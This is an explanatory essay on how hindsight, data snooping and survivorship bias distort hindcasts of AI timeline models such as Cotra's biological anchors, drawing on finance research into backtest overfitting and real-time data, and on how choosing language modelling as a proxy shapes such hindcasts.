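# Look-ahead bias and data snooping in hindcasts of AI forecasting models

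## What is a hindcast of an AI forecasting model, and how does hindsight get into it?

In a hindcast, an analyst runs a forecasting model as if from an earlier date and compares the forecast with what has happened since. The earlier date is called the vantage date, and the quantity being forecast is the target. For example, a hindcast with a vantage date of 2016 might have as its target the amount of computation in the largest AI training run of 2020. The equivalent in finance is a backtest, in which an analyst applies a trading rule to past prices and works out what it would have earned.

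People hindcast models of AI progress because the events these models forecast may be decades off, and few people want to wait that long to learn whether a method works. But whoever reruns such a model today knows things that nobody knew in 2016: that very large neural networks would pull ahead of other kinds of AI, that companies would spend heavily on training them, and which other forecasts would fail. The forecasting company FutureSearch points out that quantitative traders constantly backtest their rules but nobody backtests a human trader, because a person "cannot selectively forget the past". A model of AI timelines falls somewhere between a trading rule and a human trader, because it is a formula but a person fills in most of the inputs by judgement.

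### How a compute-based timeline model works

In the 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that human-level AI would follow once ordinary computers matched the computing capacity of the brain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this argument "hardware parity". Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thought such forecasts left out most of the computation needed, because finding the program that the brain runs could take vastly more than running it. Her 2020 report on "biological anchors" tries to estimate how much computation that search would take. She released it as a draft, with a model written in Python, and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that its specific estimates were "very much in flux".

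She wanted to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. She defined this to Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Nobody can directly measure how far away that is, so as a stand-in she forecast the year in which some project could afford the computation to train a single AI model with that effect.

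The model starts with R, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Since no such model existed, Cotra took reference quantities from biology, which she called anchors. All of them depend on an estimate of how fast the brain computes. A synapse fires about once a second, each firing counts as one to ten operations, and the total for the brain is about 10^15 operations per second. The lifetime anchor adds this up from birth to adulthood. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons. Three neural network anchors, which receive most of the weight, estimate the computation needed to train an artificial network somewhat larger than the brain, based on how training computation has grown with network size so far. A genome anchor uses the size of the human genome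 as the number of adjustable values in the network.

These give medians from about 10^28 operations for the lifetime anchor to 10^41 for the evolution anchor, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual guide to the report. Much of the spread among the neural network anchors comes from different assumptions about how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. That takes about a second for guessing the next word in a sentence, but it could take months or years for something like scientific research, and each training example then requires correspondingly more computation. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into a single probability distribution over R, which spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

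The other half of the model deals with what a project could afford. Call S(t) the money that a developer would spend on its largest training run in year t, H(t) the operations that a dollar buys, and A(t) the efficiency of algorithms relative to 2020. Training a transformative model becomes affordable in the first year for which

S(t) × H(t) × A(t) ≥ R

The left side is effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Cotra projected each factor separately. According to Epoch AI's summary, spending doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP; the price of computation halves about every two and a half years and levels off after falling a millionfold; and algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, up to a cap that varies with the anchor.

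In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a 2021 summary for lay readers, Karnofsky estimated that training a brain-sized model on the longest and hardest tasks would then have cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. The cost falls every year and the budget available for training rises, and the forecast date is when the budget covers the cost.

As a simplified example, suppose that R is 10^34 operations and that a $1 billion training run in 2025 delivers 10^27 operations of effective compute. Effective compute must then grow by a factor of ten million, or a little over 23 doublings. Higher spending adds half a doubling a year, cheaper hardware adds 0.4, and better algorithms, which double effective compute every two and a half years, add another 0.4. At 1.3 doublings a year, effective compute reaches R after about 18 years, in 2043, when the training run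 costs around $500 billion. That is still under Cotra's spending ceiling, which she described to Filan as basically a trillion dollars.

The full model repeats this for the whole distribution over R. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the share of that distribution below the effective compute available that year. Epoch AI's guide reports probabilities of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and Cotra rounded her median to 2050.

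### What there is to check

Transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived, since the economy does not yet double every two and a half years. Hindcasts therefore cannot compare the date her model predicts with the true one. They can only test intermediate targets: the computation in the largest training run of a given year, the money spent on it, the price of hardware, or scores on some test of ability.

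A hindcast of training computation, spending or hardware prices tests only the left side of the inequality. It does not test the requirement R, which is estimated from the anchors and made the report distinctive. Two forecasters who agree on S, H and A will hindcast the largest training run of 2020 equally well, even if one sets R a billion times higher than the other and their dates for transformative AI differ by decades.

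Cotra gave less weight to low values of R that implied a transformative model could already be trained for a small sum, because if it cost a million dollars somebody would have trained one. Each year since 2020 without transformative AI extends that argument slightly. The argument can't distinguish the middle anchors from the high ones, though, because nobody has trained a model with anything near as much computation as those anchors imply.

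The biological anchors model is also hard to check against test scores, because it does not produce any. Cotra avoided forecasting from what AI systems could visibly do, since people disagree so much about how to measure progress. She had heard readings of the same record that implied timelines from a couple of years to a thousand. To check her model against a benchmark, one must first link effective compute to performance on some measurable kind of task, used as a proxy for general progress. Whoever chooses that proxy today knows which kinds of task AI has since mastered.

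### Hindcasts, frozen forecasts and updated models

People often say that a forecast "held up" without distinguishing three quite different exercises.

In a hindcast, someone reconstructs afterwards a forecast that nobody wrote down at the time. A frozen forecast is one that its author published before the outcome and that others score as written. For example, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* scores the numerical predictions of AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, and comments on the rest of the text passage by passage. Hindsight can still affect the grading, for instance in deciding whether a vague sentence came true, but it cannot change the forecast. Cotra's 2020 report is now a frozen forecast too, and a reader can compare its assumed growth rates with those of the years that followed.

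An updated model keeps the old structure but uses new numbers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2023 successor of Cotra's model gave a date of 2030 when John Crox put in recent measurements. The vantage date of that run is 2025, so it shows what the structure implies now, not what anyone using it in 2016 or 2020 would have forecast.

Published hindcasts of AI progress mostly concern trend lines on intermediate targets. For example, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by the research organisation METR, extends a trend fitted to recent AI systems back to older ones. Nobody appears to have published a full rerun of the biological anchors model as of 2010 or 2016, and the reruns used as examples here are constructed.

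The closest thing to a real rerun is a passage in Cotra's conversation with Filan. She called her model "kind of timeless" because, apart from some progress in neuroscience, someone could have made the basic argument about the brain at any time since about 1950. A forecaster in 1960 might have chosen the same R as Cotra. That forecaster would then have assumed decades of algorithmic progress, and so put the requirement in 2020 one to three orders of magnitude below Cotra's own 2020 estimate. The same method therefore gives different answers for 2020 when applied in 1960 and in 2020.

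Cotra offered two defences. She compared human designs with their natural counterparts, such as cameras with eyes, to judge how far engineering now lags behind evolution. That comparison would have looked worse in 1960. She also made her distribution wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would not change the overall picture. She conceded that in 2010 she could not have determined whether a transformative model should be half an order of magnitude or a full order of magnitude larger than the brain.

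The second defence seems right, but it covers only R. A rerun from 2010 would also need a spending path and rates of improvement for hardware and algorithms, and whoever chose them would already know what happened in the 2010s.

### Three errors in one rerun

For example, a hindcast could rerun biological anchors, starting from the end of 2016, to forecast the effective compute of the largest training run of 2020. That run produced GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and took roughly 10^23 operations.

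Look-ahead bias is error from using information that was not available at the vantage date. The rerun needs a rate for projecting algorithmic progress. Cotra's main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved about every 16 months. They published in 2020 and used systems released up to 2019, so a forecaster in 2016 could not have had the figure. The evidence available in 2016 was a 2013 survey by Katja Grace, mostly about fields other than machine learning, which a colleague of Cotra's read as consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Over the four years to 2020, the 16-month figure implies an eightfold gain, while the older range implies anything from 2.5-fold to 13-fold. The 16-month figure is within the range a forecaster in 2016 might have guessed, and on its own it might not shift the central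 estimate much, but it makes the rerun's forecast look far more certain than the evidence in 2016 justified.

Data snooping means trying many choices on the same data and keeping those that fit, without accounting for how many were tried. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, so a trend fitted from 1960 onwards will be much flatter than one fitted from 2010. The analyst might try starting years of 1960, 1990, 2010 and 2012, and report only the one whose forecast is close to GPT-3. Each fit uses only data from before 2017 and might be defensible alone, but choosing between them by their closeness to GPT-3 uses information from 2020.

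The choice of data window can change a forecast greatly, as METR's exploratory work for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) shows. METR measured the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete with a 50% chance of success. The horizon doubled about every six months when METR used systems from 2023 to 2025, but about every three months when it used only systems from 2024. Over two years, those rates would give 16-fold and 256-fold increases. METR concluded that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust, so it collected results for older systems such as GPT-2. The recent trend then looked somewhat faster than the long-term one, but the difference was within the margin of error.

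Survivorship bias is error from studying only the cases that lasted or succeeded. An analyst who compiles the important AI systems of 2010 to 2016 today will probably start with the ones people still talk about, which are mostly neural networks whose successors grew. Projects that stalled or never needed much computation are left out. The growth rate in the table then describes only the winners, which a forecaster in 2016 could not have confidently identified. Survivorship bias also affects which forecasting model gets rerun. Biological anchors is tempting to rerun partly because, according to Astral Codex Ten, it "nailed the scaling hypothesis", the idea that more computation would keep producing more capable systems.

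### Data, parameter values and structure

Besides the kinds of error above, it helps to know which part of the model contains the hindsight, because that determines how hard it is to remove.

Hindsight enters the data through figures from after the vantage date, including later corrections to earlier figures. Epoch AI found that an influential OpenAI analysis had overestimated growth in training computation, with evidence that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published the analysis. A hindcast from that publication date has to use OpenAI's mistaken figure, because that is what a forecaster would have had at the time. Data exactly as they stood on a given date are called point-in-time data, and analysts can often recover them where an archive exists.

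Parameter values, such as growth rates, ceilings and the weights on the anchors, are harder to check for hindsight. Many rest on judgement with little evidence behind it. Cotra told Filan that she had "basically nothing to go on" for the points at which algorithmic progress would level off. The forecast dates depend heavily on such choices. In the simplified calculation above, replacing the algorithmic doubling time of two and a half years with the threefold yearly gain that Epoch later measured moves the crossing from 2043 to 2034, with everything else unchanged. An analyst who sets a rate for a 2016 rerun may cite only sources from before 2017 and still lean towards the end of the plausible range that events have since favoured. A reader cannot easily detect this, because a judgement has no publication date to check.

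Before anyone enters a number, the rerun already assumes that computation is the main bottleneck, that one large trained network is the path to watch, and that hardware, spending and algorithms multiply together smoothly. These assumptions are the model's structure. Epoch AI's guide gives several reasons for treating computation as the bottleneck. Many algorithms that succeeded in the deep learning era were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computation. Training computation had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had grown 44-fold since 2012. Scaling laws, which are measured relationships between size and performance, suggested predictable returns to larger runs. A forecaster in 2016 had some of the evidence for the first two reasons, but the scaling laws Cotra relied on date from 2020.

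The structure is not entirely a product of hindsight. Moravec and Kurzweil tied AI to hardware in the 1990s, and Cotra notes that machine learning theory had long suggested that the data needed for training grow roughly in line with model size. Somebody in 2016 could have built something like biological anchors, but it is unclear whether anyone would have. By Cotra's account, many people did not take the hardware forecasts seriously, and even around 2020 opinion tended to split between those who expected human-level AI any day and those who thought deep learning would not get there for perhaps 70 years. Deleting every figure from after 2016 does not settle whether anyone would have chosen this structure then, since the rerun begins by assuming it.

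## What has finance learned about backtests that look better than they should?

The errors that affect a rerun of biological anchors also affect backtests, and finance researchers have had far more data to measure them with. New prices arrive every trading day, so a rule that looked good only because of a flaw in the backtest soon loses money for someone who trades on it. Researchers can therefore estimate the size of some of these errors, and they have developed corrections for data snooping.

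### Accounts that nobody had read yet

Suppose an investor buys shares whose price is low compared with the company's profits. To backtest this strategy for 31 December 1975, an analyst needs the share price and the latest profits known that day. The price was available, but the company published its 1975 profits weeks or months later. Because a database lists those profits under 1975, an analyst who matches prices to profits by year simulates buying in December with information that wasn't public until, say, March.

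This makes the rule look better than it is. Suppose a company's shares cost $50 in December and its last reported profit was $4 a share, so investors were paying 12.5 times profits. Its 1975 profit turns out to be $8 a share. In the database the shares seem to have cost only 6.25 times profits, so the analyst's program picks them. The price jumps when the company announces the profit in March, and the analyst attributes the gain to buying cheap shares. Another company at the same price, whose profit collapsed, looks expensive in the database, so the program avoids it just before its price falls. The rule would appear to make money even if cheap shares did no better than others.

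Compustat, the standard database of American company accounts, had this problem and a second one. When its compilers added a company, they also filled in its accounts for earlier years. They were more likely to add companies that had grown important, so the records for an early year include small companies that later did well but lack similar ones that didn't.

In *Sample-Dependent Results Using Accounting and Market Data*, Banz and Breen (1986) compared the standard Compustat database with one free of both defects. Portfolios they chose from the two databases earned significantly different returns. When they tested a hypothesis about accounts and prices, their conclusion also depended on which database they used.

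An earlier case looks more dramatic but is harder to interpret. Latané and Jones had reported an abnormal return of about 40% from grouping companies by how far their quarterly profits departed from expectations. When Reinganum (1981) collected the profit figures from the *Wall Street Journal* instead of the Compustat tapes, the abnormal return disappeared. He also changed other parts of the test, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the data source.

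The remedy for look-ahead bias is to use each figure only from the date it became public, so a rerun of biological anchors as of 2016 cannot use the 16-month halving time. But checking dates does little for a language model whose training data already covers the events.

### Funds that no longer exist

Survivorship bias is easiest to measure in mutual funds, because companies close bad ones and some databases then drop them. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002) assembled monthly returns for all the diversified American share funds they could find from 1962 to 1995. Of the 2,071 funds, 725 had disappeared by the end of 1995, most through mergers or liquidation. The funds that disappeared had done about 4% a year worse than the survivors.

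An analyst who looks only at surviving funds will overestimate how well funds perform. After adjustment for risk, a portfolio of all the funds lost 0.15% a month, while a portfolio of only the survivors lost 0.07%, about half as much.

The bias from leaving out dead funds grows with the length of the period studied. Carhart and colleagues put together every sample that a researcher might have compiled from their data and compared the average return with and without the dead funds. The bias was 0.07% a year in one-year samples, 0.37% in five-year samples and 0.66% in ten-year samples, and it levelled off at about 1% in samples longer than 15 years.

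Their explanation is that companies seem to judge funds on several years of performance together. If companies closed a fund after a single bad year, each year of the sample would be missing only that year's bad performers, and the bias would not depend on the sample's length. If companies instead review the last three years' performance every year, a return from the middle of a long sample counts towards three successive reviews, and the fund had to pass all of them to remain in the database. A return from the final year has faced only one review. Longer samples have a larger share of heavily filtered years, so their average bias is larger.

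The effect also varies with the kind of test and with how failures drop out of the data, as Carhart (1997) found in an earlier paper of the same title. Elton, Gruber and Blake tried to avoid the problem by following every fund listed in a 1977 directory until 1993, keeping each fund's returns up to the date of any merger. Even a list like this omits funds that died before it was compiled, and its funds disappear more slowly (2.3% a year, against 3.6% for the full population), so the result still depends on which funds are in the cohort.

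Filtering can also create false patterns. Brown and colleagues (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, considered funds with the same expected return but different levels of risk. If companies close any fund that does badly in a given year, the risky funds that remain are disproportionately lucky ones. These funds will have high returns in both halves of the sample, so past performance appears to predict future performance. Their numerical examples showed that this effect could account for the evidence of predictability available at the time.

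When funds drop out based on several years of returns, the bias can go the other way. A fund that lost in both halves of that period has probably gone, while a fund that lost in one half and won in the other is still there, so the survivors seem to switch between winning and losing. In the real data, Carhart and colleagues found that leaving out dead funds weakened the evidence of persistence. Even the direction of the error depends on how the failures dropped out, and nobody has written down such a rule for forgotten AI projects.

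Adding failed funds back into the data still leaves some bias. Companies tend to close funds after bad luck as well as bad management, so a closed fund's record usually understates its managers' skill.

### Judging policy on figures that came later

Official statistics change after publication. Agencies release a first estimate of a quarter's output soon after the quarter ends, revise it as better data come in, and every few years change definitions and recompute past figures. Economists who test an idea on today's figures therefore use numbers that policymakers did not have at the time.

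The best-known example concerns a formula that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 for the interest rate set by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank:

R = 1 + 1.5π + 0.5y

R is the recommended rate in percent, π is inflation over the past four quarters, and y is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its sustainable level. The formula attracted a lot of attention because it was surprisingly close to the rates the Federal Reserve had set since 1987.

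Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, worked out what the formula would have recommended at the time, using the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff had prepared for the policymakers' meetings. For 1987 to 1992, the differences between these recommendations and those based on revised data had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points, and the largest was almost two points. The actual rate's deviations from the formula had a standard deviation of 0.52 points on revised data and 0.68 on real-time data, while the rate's quarterly changes had a standard deviation of 0.54. Forecasting no change each quarter would therefore have been more accurate than the formula on real-time data, and nearly as accurate as the formula on revised data.

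Revised data also led people to explain something that hadn't happened. With the revised figures, the actual rate in 1992 seemed lower than the formula recommended, and some observers attributed this to the Federal Reserve cushioning an economy that faced financial "headwinds". Orphanides found that with the figures available at the time, the actual rate was higher than the formula recommended, because the recovery from the recession looked much weaker then than it did after the revisions.

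Six years of quarterly data is a small sample. A later study, *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2001), covers 1966 to 1995. Other researchers had used reconstructed data to argue that inflation was high in the 1970s because the Federal Reserve reacted too weakly to expected inflation. With the information policymakers had at the time, the reaction looks strong both before and after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979.

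Revisions to economic data vary in importance, but some are huge. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, compiled a point-in-time record of the main American statistics as they stood in the middle of each quarter from 1965 on. The 1995 data showed business investment growing by 5.7% a year in the early 1990s, while the 1999 data showed 2.7%, largely because of a new method of calculation.

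Croushore and Stark then forecast output growth for each year with a simple model that uses only past growth. They ran it once on the figures available at each date and once on the revised figures. The typical error was 2.38 percentage points with the figures available at the time and 2.40 with the revised ones, so later data gave no advantage in this case. The gap was around 0.2 points in some five-year periods, and they suspected that other kinds of model would be more sensitive. They cite a study by Diebold and Rudebusch, which found that an official index of leading indicators predicted industrial production much worse in real time than its revised version appeared to.

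In the same exercise, the choice of which output data to treat as the truth made a bigger difference. When Croushore and Stark scored the real-time forecasts against the data as they stood just before the next major revision, instead of the 1999 data, the error rose from 2.38 to 2.80. Anyone who runs a hindcast of AI progress also makes this choice, since estimates of the computation used in past training runs change too.

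### The best of many useless variants

Better data can reduce all the problems described so far, but data snooping can happen even with perfect data. An analyst who uses only figures that were available on the vantage date and includes every failure can still produce a misleading backtest by trying enough rules.

Imagine 20 variants of a forecasting model, all useless. Their forecasts of the largest training run of 2020 are scattered evenly over five orders of magnitude, and the analyst counts a forecast as a success if it falls in a window half an order of magnitude wide around the truth. Each variant then has a 10% chance of success. If the variants are independent, the chance that they all miss is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so at least one succeeds with probability

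1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

Seven variants are enough to make at least one success more likely than not, and a researcher can easily reach 20 without noticing. Four starting years for the trend, three proxies, three spending paths and two rates of algorithmic progress make 72 variants. If those were independent, the probability of at least one success would be above 99.9%.

With a score instead of a simple hit or miss, one can work out how good the best useless variant will look. Suppose that each variant's score is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. For N independent variants, the expected value of the highest score is approximately

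E[best of N] ≈ (1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))

Z(p) is the value that a normal draw falls below with probability p, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The first Z is the score that one variant in N would exceed. The best score tends to be somewhat higher, because a variant that exceeds this level may do so by a wide margin, and the second Z accounts for that. The weights come from the limiting distribution of the largest of N normal draws as N grows.

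For N = 10, the two values of Z are 1.28 and 1.79, and the formula gives 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79, or about 1.57. For N = 100, they are 2.33 and 2.68, giving 2.53. The exact values are 1.54 and 2.51, so the approximation is slightly too high. An analyst who tries 100 worthless variants should expect the best one to score about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. A single worthless variant chosen in advance would score that high less than 1% of the time.

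### Correcting for the search

The mathematicians David Bailey, Jonathan Borwein and Qiji Jim Zhu and the fund manager Marcos López de Prado turned this arithmetic into advice for people who backtest trading rules. They measure a rule's performance by its Sharpe ratio, its average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of its returns. An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 is good. The measured ratio is noisy over short periods. If a rule has no value, it will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y over y years, or 0.45 for five years.

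The minimum backtest length follows in two steps. The best of N useless rules will have an expected Sharpe ratio of E[best of N]/√y. Setting this equal to a target S and solving for y gives

minimum length in years ≈ (E[best of N] / S)²

With a shorter backtest, the analyst should expect to find a Sharpe ratio of S even if every rule is worthless. The results for a target of 1 are as follows.

| Useless rules tried | Expected best score, in standard deviations | Minimum backtest length |
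|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.5 years |
| 45 | 2.24 | 5 years |
| 100 | 2.53 | 6.4 years |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 10.6 years |

An analyst who has tried more than about 45 independent rules on five years of data learns very little from a best Sharpe ratio of 1. With a longer backtest, luck from trying many rules is no longer the expected explanation for that result, but this doesn't prove that the rule works.

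One might think that it is enough to keep back the last few years of data and test the chosen rule on them. That works once. An analyst who goes back, adjusts the rule and tries the same years again has made them part of the search, and the final result will carry no sign of this. The same four researchers therefore proposed a way to estimate the probability of backtest overfitting, which uses all the data in both roles:

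1. Put the returns of all N rules in a table, with one column for each rule and one row for each period.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, say 16.
3. Choose half of the blocks for selection and leave the other half for testing. There are 12,870 ways of choosing 8 blocks out of 16.
4. For each of these splits, find the rule with the best Sharpe ratio in the selection half and see where it ranks among all N rules in the testing half.
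5. The probability of overfitting is the share of splits in which the selected rule comes out below the median in the testing half.

If all the rules are worthless, the winner in one half of the data does no better than average in the other, and the share of splits in which it falls below the median will be around one half. If one rule is really better than the rest, it keeps winning and the share is close to zero. The method tests the whole selection process, so an analyst can't use it without the returns of every rule tried, including the failures.

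Bailey and López de Prado's deflated Sharpe ratio applies to a single reported result. It estimates the probability that the reported rule's true Sharpe ratio is higher than the best Sharpe ratio expected among N useless rules, whereas the usual test compares it with zero. That expected best is the formula above multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the rules tried.

For example, an analyst tries 100 rules whose annual Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, and reports the best one, with a ratio of 1.5 over five years. That is 3.4 standard errors above zero, which would make the analyst more than 99.9% confident that the rule works. But the best of 100 useless rules would have an expected ratio of about 1.27 (0.5 × 2.53). The reported ratio is only half a standard error above that, so the confidence drops to about 70%. The full formula also widens the standard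 error when returns have occasional large losses, as they often do, because a rule with such returns can look steady for years.

All this assumes that N counts independent rules, but real rules overlap. In 2000, the econometrician Halbert White published a method, the Reality Check, that doesn't require counting independent rules. The analyst picks a benchmark, such as holding the whole market, and computes each rule's advantage over it in each period. The test statistic is the largest average advantage among the rules. To find out how large it could get by luck, the analyst builds thousands of artificial histories by drawing blocks of periods at random from the real one, using the same periods for every rule. In each artificial history, the analyst subtracts each rule's real average advantage, so that no rule has any true advantage left, and records the largest average that remains. The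 p-value is the share of artificial histories in which this exceeds the real winner's average advantage.

Each artificial history uses the same periods for all rules, so near-copies of a rule perform alike in it and add little to the chance of a lucky result. A hundred near-copies therefore count as roughly one rule. The Reality Check still needs all the rules, including those nobody reported. *The History of the Cross Section of Stock Returns* (2017) points out that false positives grow with the number of tests, and that correcting for them is only possible when all the tests are known.

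### How published results have fared

Hundreds of researchers have searched the same American share prices for characteristics that predict returns, such as a company's size or recent profits, and journals tend to publish the ones that work. The usual requirement was a t-statistic of about 2, meaning that the result is at least two standard errors from zero, which happens by chance about 5% of the time. If researchers test 300 characteristics that don't predict returns, about 15 will pass by chance.

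Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu reviewed 313 papers of this kind, published and unpublished, and worked out how the threshold should have risen as the number of tests grew. The simplest adjustment divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 300 tests, each needs a p-value of 0.00017, or a t-statistic of nearly 3.8. This is strict because it aims to prevent even one false positive. They also used methods that tolerate a small proportion of false positives, and recommended in 2016 that a new predictor should have a t-statistic above 3. They could count only the tests that somebody had written up, so the true number must be higher.

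In the same year, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff took a more direct approach. They compared the average returns of 97 published predictors during each original study's sample period, between the end of that sample and publication, and after publication. Few investors could have known about a finding before it was published, so a fall in returns in the middle period should mostly reflect luck in the original sample. Returns were 26% lower in that period, and 58% lower after publication, than in the original sample.

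They treated the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of data snooping, since some investors may have heard about the results before publication. They attributed the remaining 32 points to investors reading the papers and trading on them until much of the profit was gone.

Researchers can also test predictors on years before the original sample, when investors could not yet have read about them. *The History of the Cross Section of Stock Returns* does this with company accounts from Moody's manuals that go back to 1918. Average returns were lower both before and after the original samples. The lower returns before the samples are hard to explain by investors learning about the predictors, but we would expect them if researchers had picked periods, or journals had picked papers, in which luck raised the returns.

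Others think the damage is much smaller. Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, estimated the bias for 156 published predictors and concluded that true returns are only 12% lower than the reported ones. If the predictors were mostly noise that had barely passed the threshold, their returns would cluster just above it, but the actual returns vary far too much for that. Chen and Zimmermann calculated that a t-statistic of 1.8 is enough for predictors that can get through journal review.

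The 12% is compatible with an upper limit of 26%, but 1.8 and 3 are very different thresholds. Part of the disagreement is over which search to correct for. Chen and Zimmermann start from the predictors that journals would accept, and reviewers may already weed out many characteristics that make no economic sense. A threshold of 3 is more appropriate if researchers tried a great many worthless ideas before submitting anything to a journal. After decades of work with excellent data, experts still disagree about how much of the published record comes from snooping, because nobody knows how many tests researchers ran and abandoned.

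### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Finance's methods for tracking when data became available carry over fairly well to AI forecasting, but its corrections for testing many models mostly don't, because finance has thousands of returns to work with and AI progress has only one short history.

Five years of daily trading gives about 1,260 returns, and one day's return is of little use in predicting the next day's. Longer backtests therefore reduce noise at a known rate, and an analyst can shuffle blocks of time without doing much harm. A hindcast from 2016 of the largest training run of 2020 has only one outcome, which is not enough to estimate how much a forecast's score would vary by luck. Without that estimate, analysts can't calculate the minimum backtest length or the deflated Sharpe ratio.

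Using every year from 2010 to 2020 helps less than it seems to. The computation used in the largest run grew exponentially over that decade, and any two quantities that grow exponentially will correlate whether or not they are connected. Finance deals with this by studying returns, which are changes in price, instead of prices themselves. Doing the same for AI means studying annual growth rates, and there are only ten. Treating each as a block would give 252 splits for the overfitting test, but all of them would use the same ten numbers. Many splits would also select a variant using growth from 2018 to 2020 and test it on 2012, which is a kind of look-ahead bias if the trend changed in between.

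The trend also makes it unclear what a useless forecast is. A useless trading rule earns no more than the market, and White's method compares every rule with a benchmark of that sort. But when a quantity keeps growing, a forecaster who knows nothing about AI can do quite well by extending the recent trend. A hindcast should at least beat that extrapolation, just as Taylor's formula should have beaten a forecast of no change.

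Variants of an AI model are also much more alike than 20 independent draws. They may share anchors, data on hardware prices and the assumption that computation drives progress. If the errors of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, the expected best of N is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With 100 variants and a correlation of 0.9, it falls from 2.5 standard deviations to about 0.8, slightly less than for three independent variants. The 88% in the example above is also too high for variants that tend to succeed or fail together.

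This means that trying many similar variants produces less false success than the simple formula implies. But the correction deals only with the differences between variants. If all 100 assume that larger training runs would keep bringing gains, comparing them cannot test that assumption.

The number of trials is also much harder to establish in AI than in finance. In finance one can at least count the papers, and an analyst at a trading firm can log every rule the computer runs. In AI, much of the search happened before the analyst began. Researchers spent decades on approaches that needed little computation, forecasters proposed other yardsticks, and events then showed which of them worked. An analyst who runs only one variant today may have picked it because it is already known to have worked. The log would then show N = 1 and the corrections would change nothing, so anyone who wants to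 apply them to an AI forecast has to guess how many approaches people would have considered reasonable at the vantage date.

Finance researchers can also test their results on new data more easily than AI forecasters can. McLean and Pontiff had years of new returns on 97 predictors, so a few lucky or unlucky cases made little difference to the average. A forecast of the largest training run gets one new observation a year, and each depends on the same few companies as the last.

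## Why does choosing language modelling as the proxy help a hindcast succeed?

Anyone modelling AI progress today will probably measure it by language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. This seems natural now because larger training runs have given language models a very wide range of abilities, but it would have been an unusual choice in 2010 or 2016. A hindcast that starts from those years and uses language modelling as its proxy therefore already includes one of the main things a forecaster at the time would have had to find out.

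### What the proxy decides

The proxy stands in for general progress, so it determines which past systems count as evidence and which growth rates the forecaster can measure.

Choosing language modelling as the proxy also affects the neural network anchors' estimates of R in the biological anchors model. These estimates rise in proportion to the effective horizon length, Cotra's term for how long a model must act before it gets feedback. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), the researcher Lukas Finnveden put this at about a quarter of a second for a language model, the time a person takes to process one token (a word or a piece of one). Game-playing systems have longer horizons. Cotra told Filan that the horizon was only about 7 seconds for the Atari systems of 2015, and 5 to 10 minutes for the systems playing StarCraft and Dota in 2020.

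Suppose two forecasters agree about the brain, hardware and spending, but one thinks of advanced AI as a scaled-up language model and the other as a scaled-up Atari player. The second forecaster's R is 28 times higher. In the simplified calculation earlier, where effective compute doubles 1.3 times a year, this delays the forecast date by almost four years. A third forecaster who thinks of ten-minute games of StarCraft gets an R 2,400 times higher and a delay of more than eight years. Cotra expected horizons to lengthen as researchers took on harder tasks, so she spread her weight over a wide range of horizons.

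The choice of proxy matters more when the target is an ability than when it is only the size of the largest training run. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day. OpenAI had estimated about half that, 1,860, for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published three years earlier, in 2017. A forecaster who followed only games might therefore have predicted the size of GPT-3's training run quite well, but would have had little reason to expect a system that could translate, do arithmetic and solve anagrams after seeing a few examples.

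### What a forecaster could have defended

At least six proxies had something going for them in 2010 or 2016.

| Proxy | Case for it in 2010 | Case for it in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | A large public competition, the ImageNet challenge, began that year | Error rates had fallen every year since 2012 |
| Speech recognition | Decades of standard tests and some commercial products | Microsoft reported matching professional transcribers on one test |
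| Translation | Free online services and an automatic way of scoring them | Google moved its service to neural networks |
| Board games and Atari | Chess programs beat champions, but Go programs didn't | AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and systems learned Atari games from the screen |
| Robotics | Driverless cars had completed test courses set by an American military agency | Several companies were testing driverless cars on roads |
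| Language modelling | A component of speech and translation systems | Still mainly a component, though neural networks were setting records |

Some people used yardsticks other than benchmarks. Cotra had heard people argue that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and so was a thousand years away, and others argue that it had more or less solved vision, hearing, movement and language and only had to combine them. One could also ask whether AI would match a bee, then a fish, then a bird, or whether it would behave like a baby and then a toddler.

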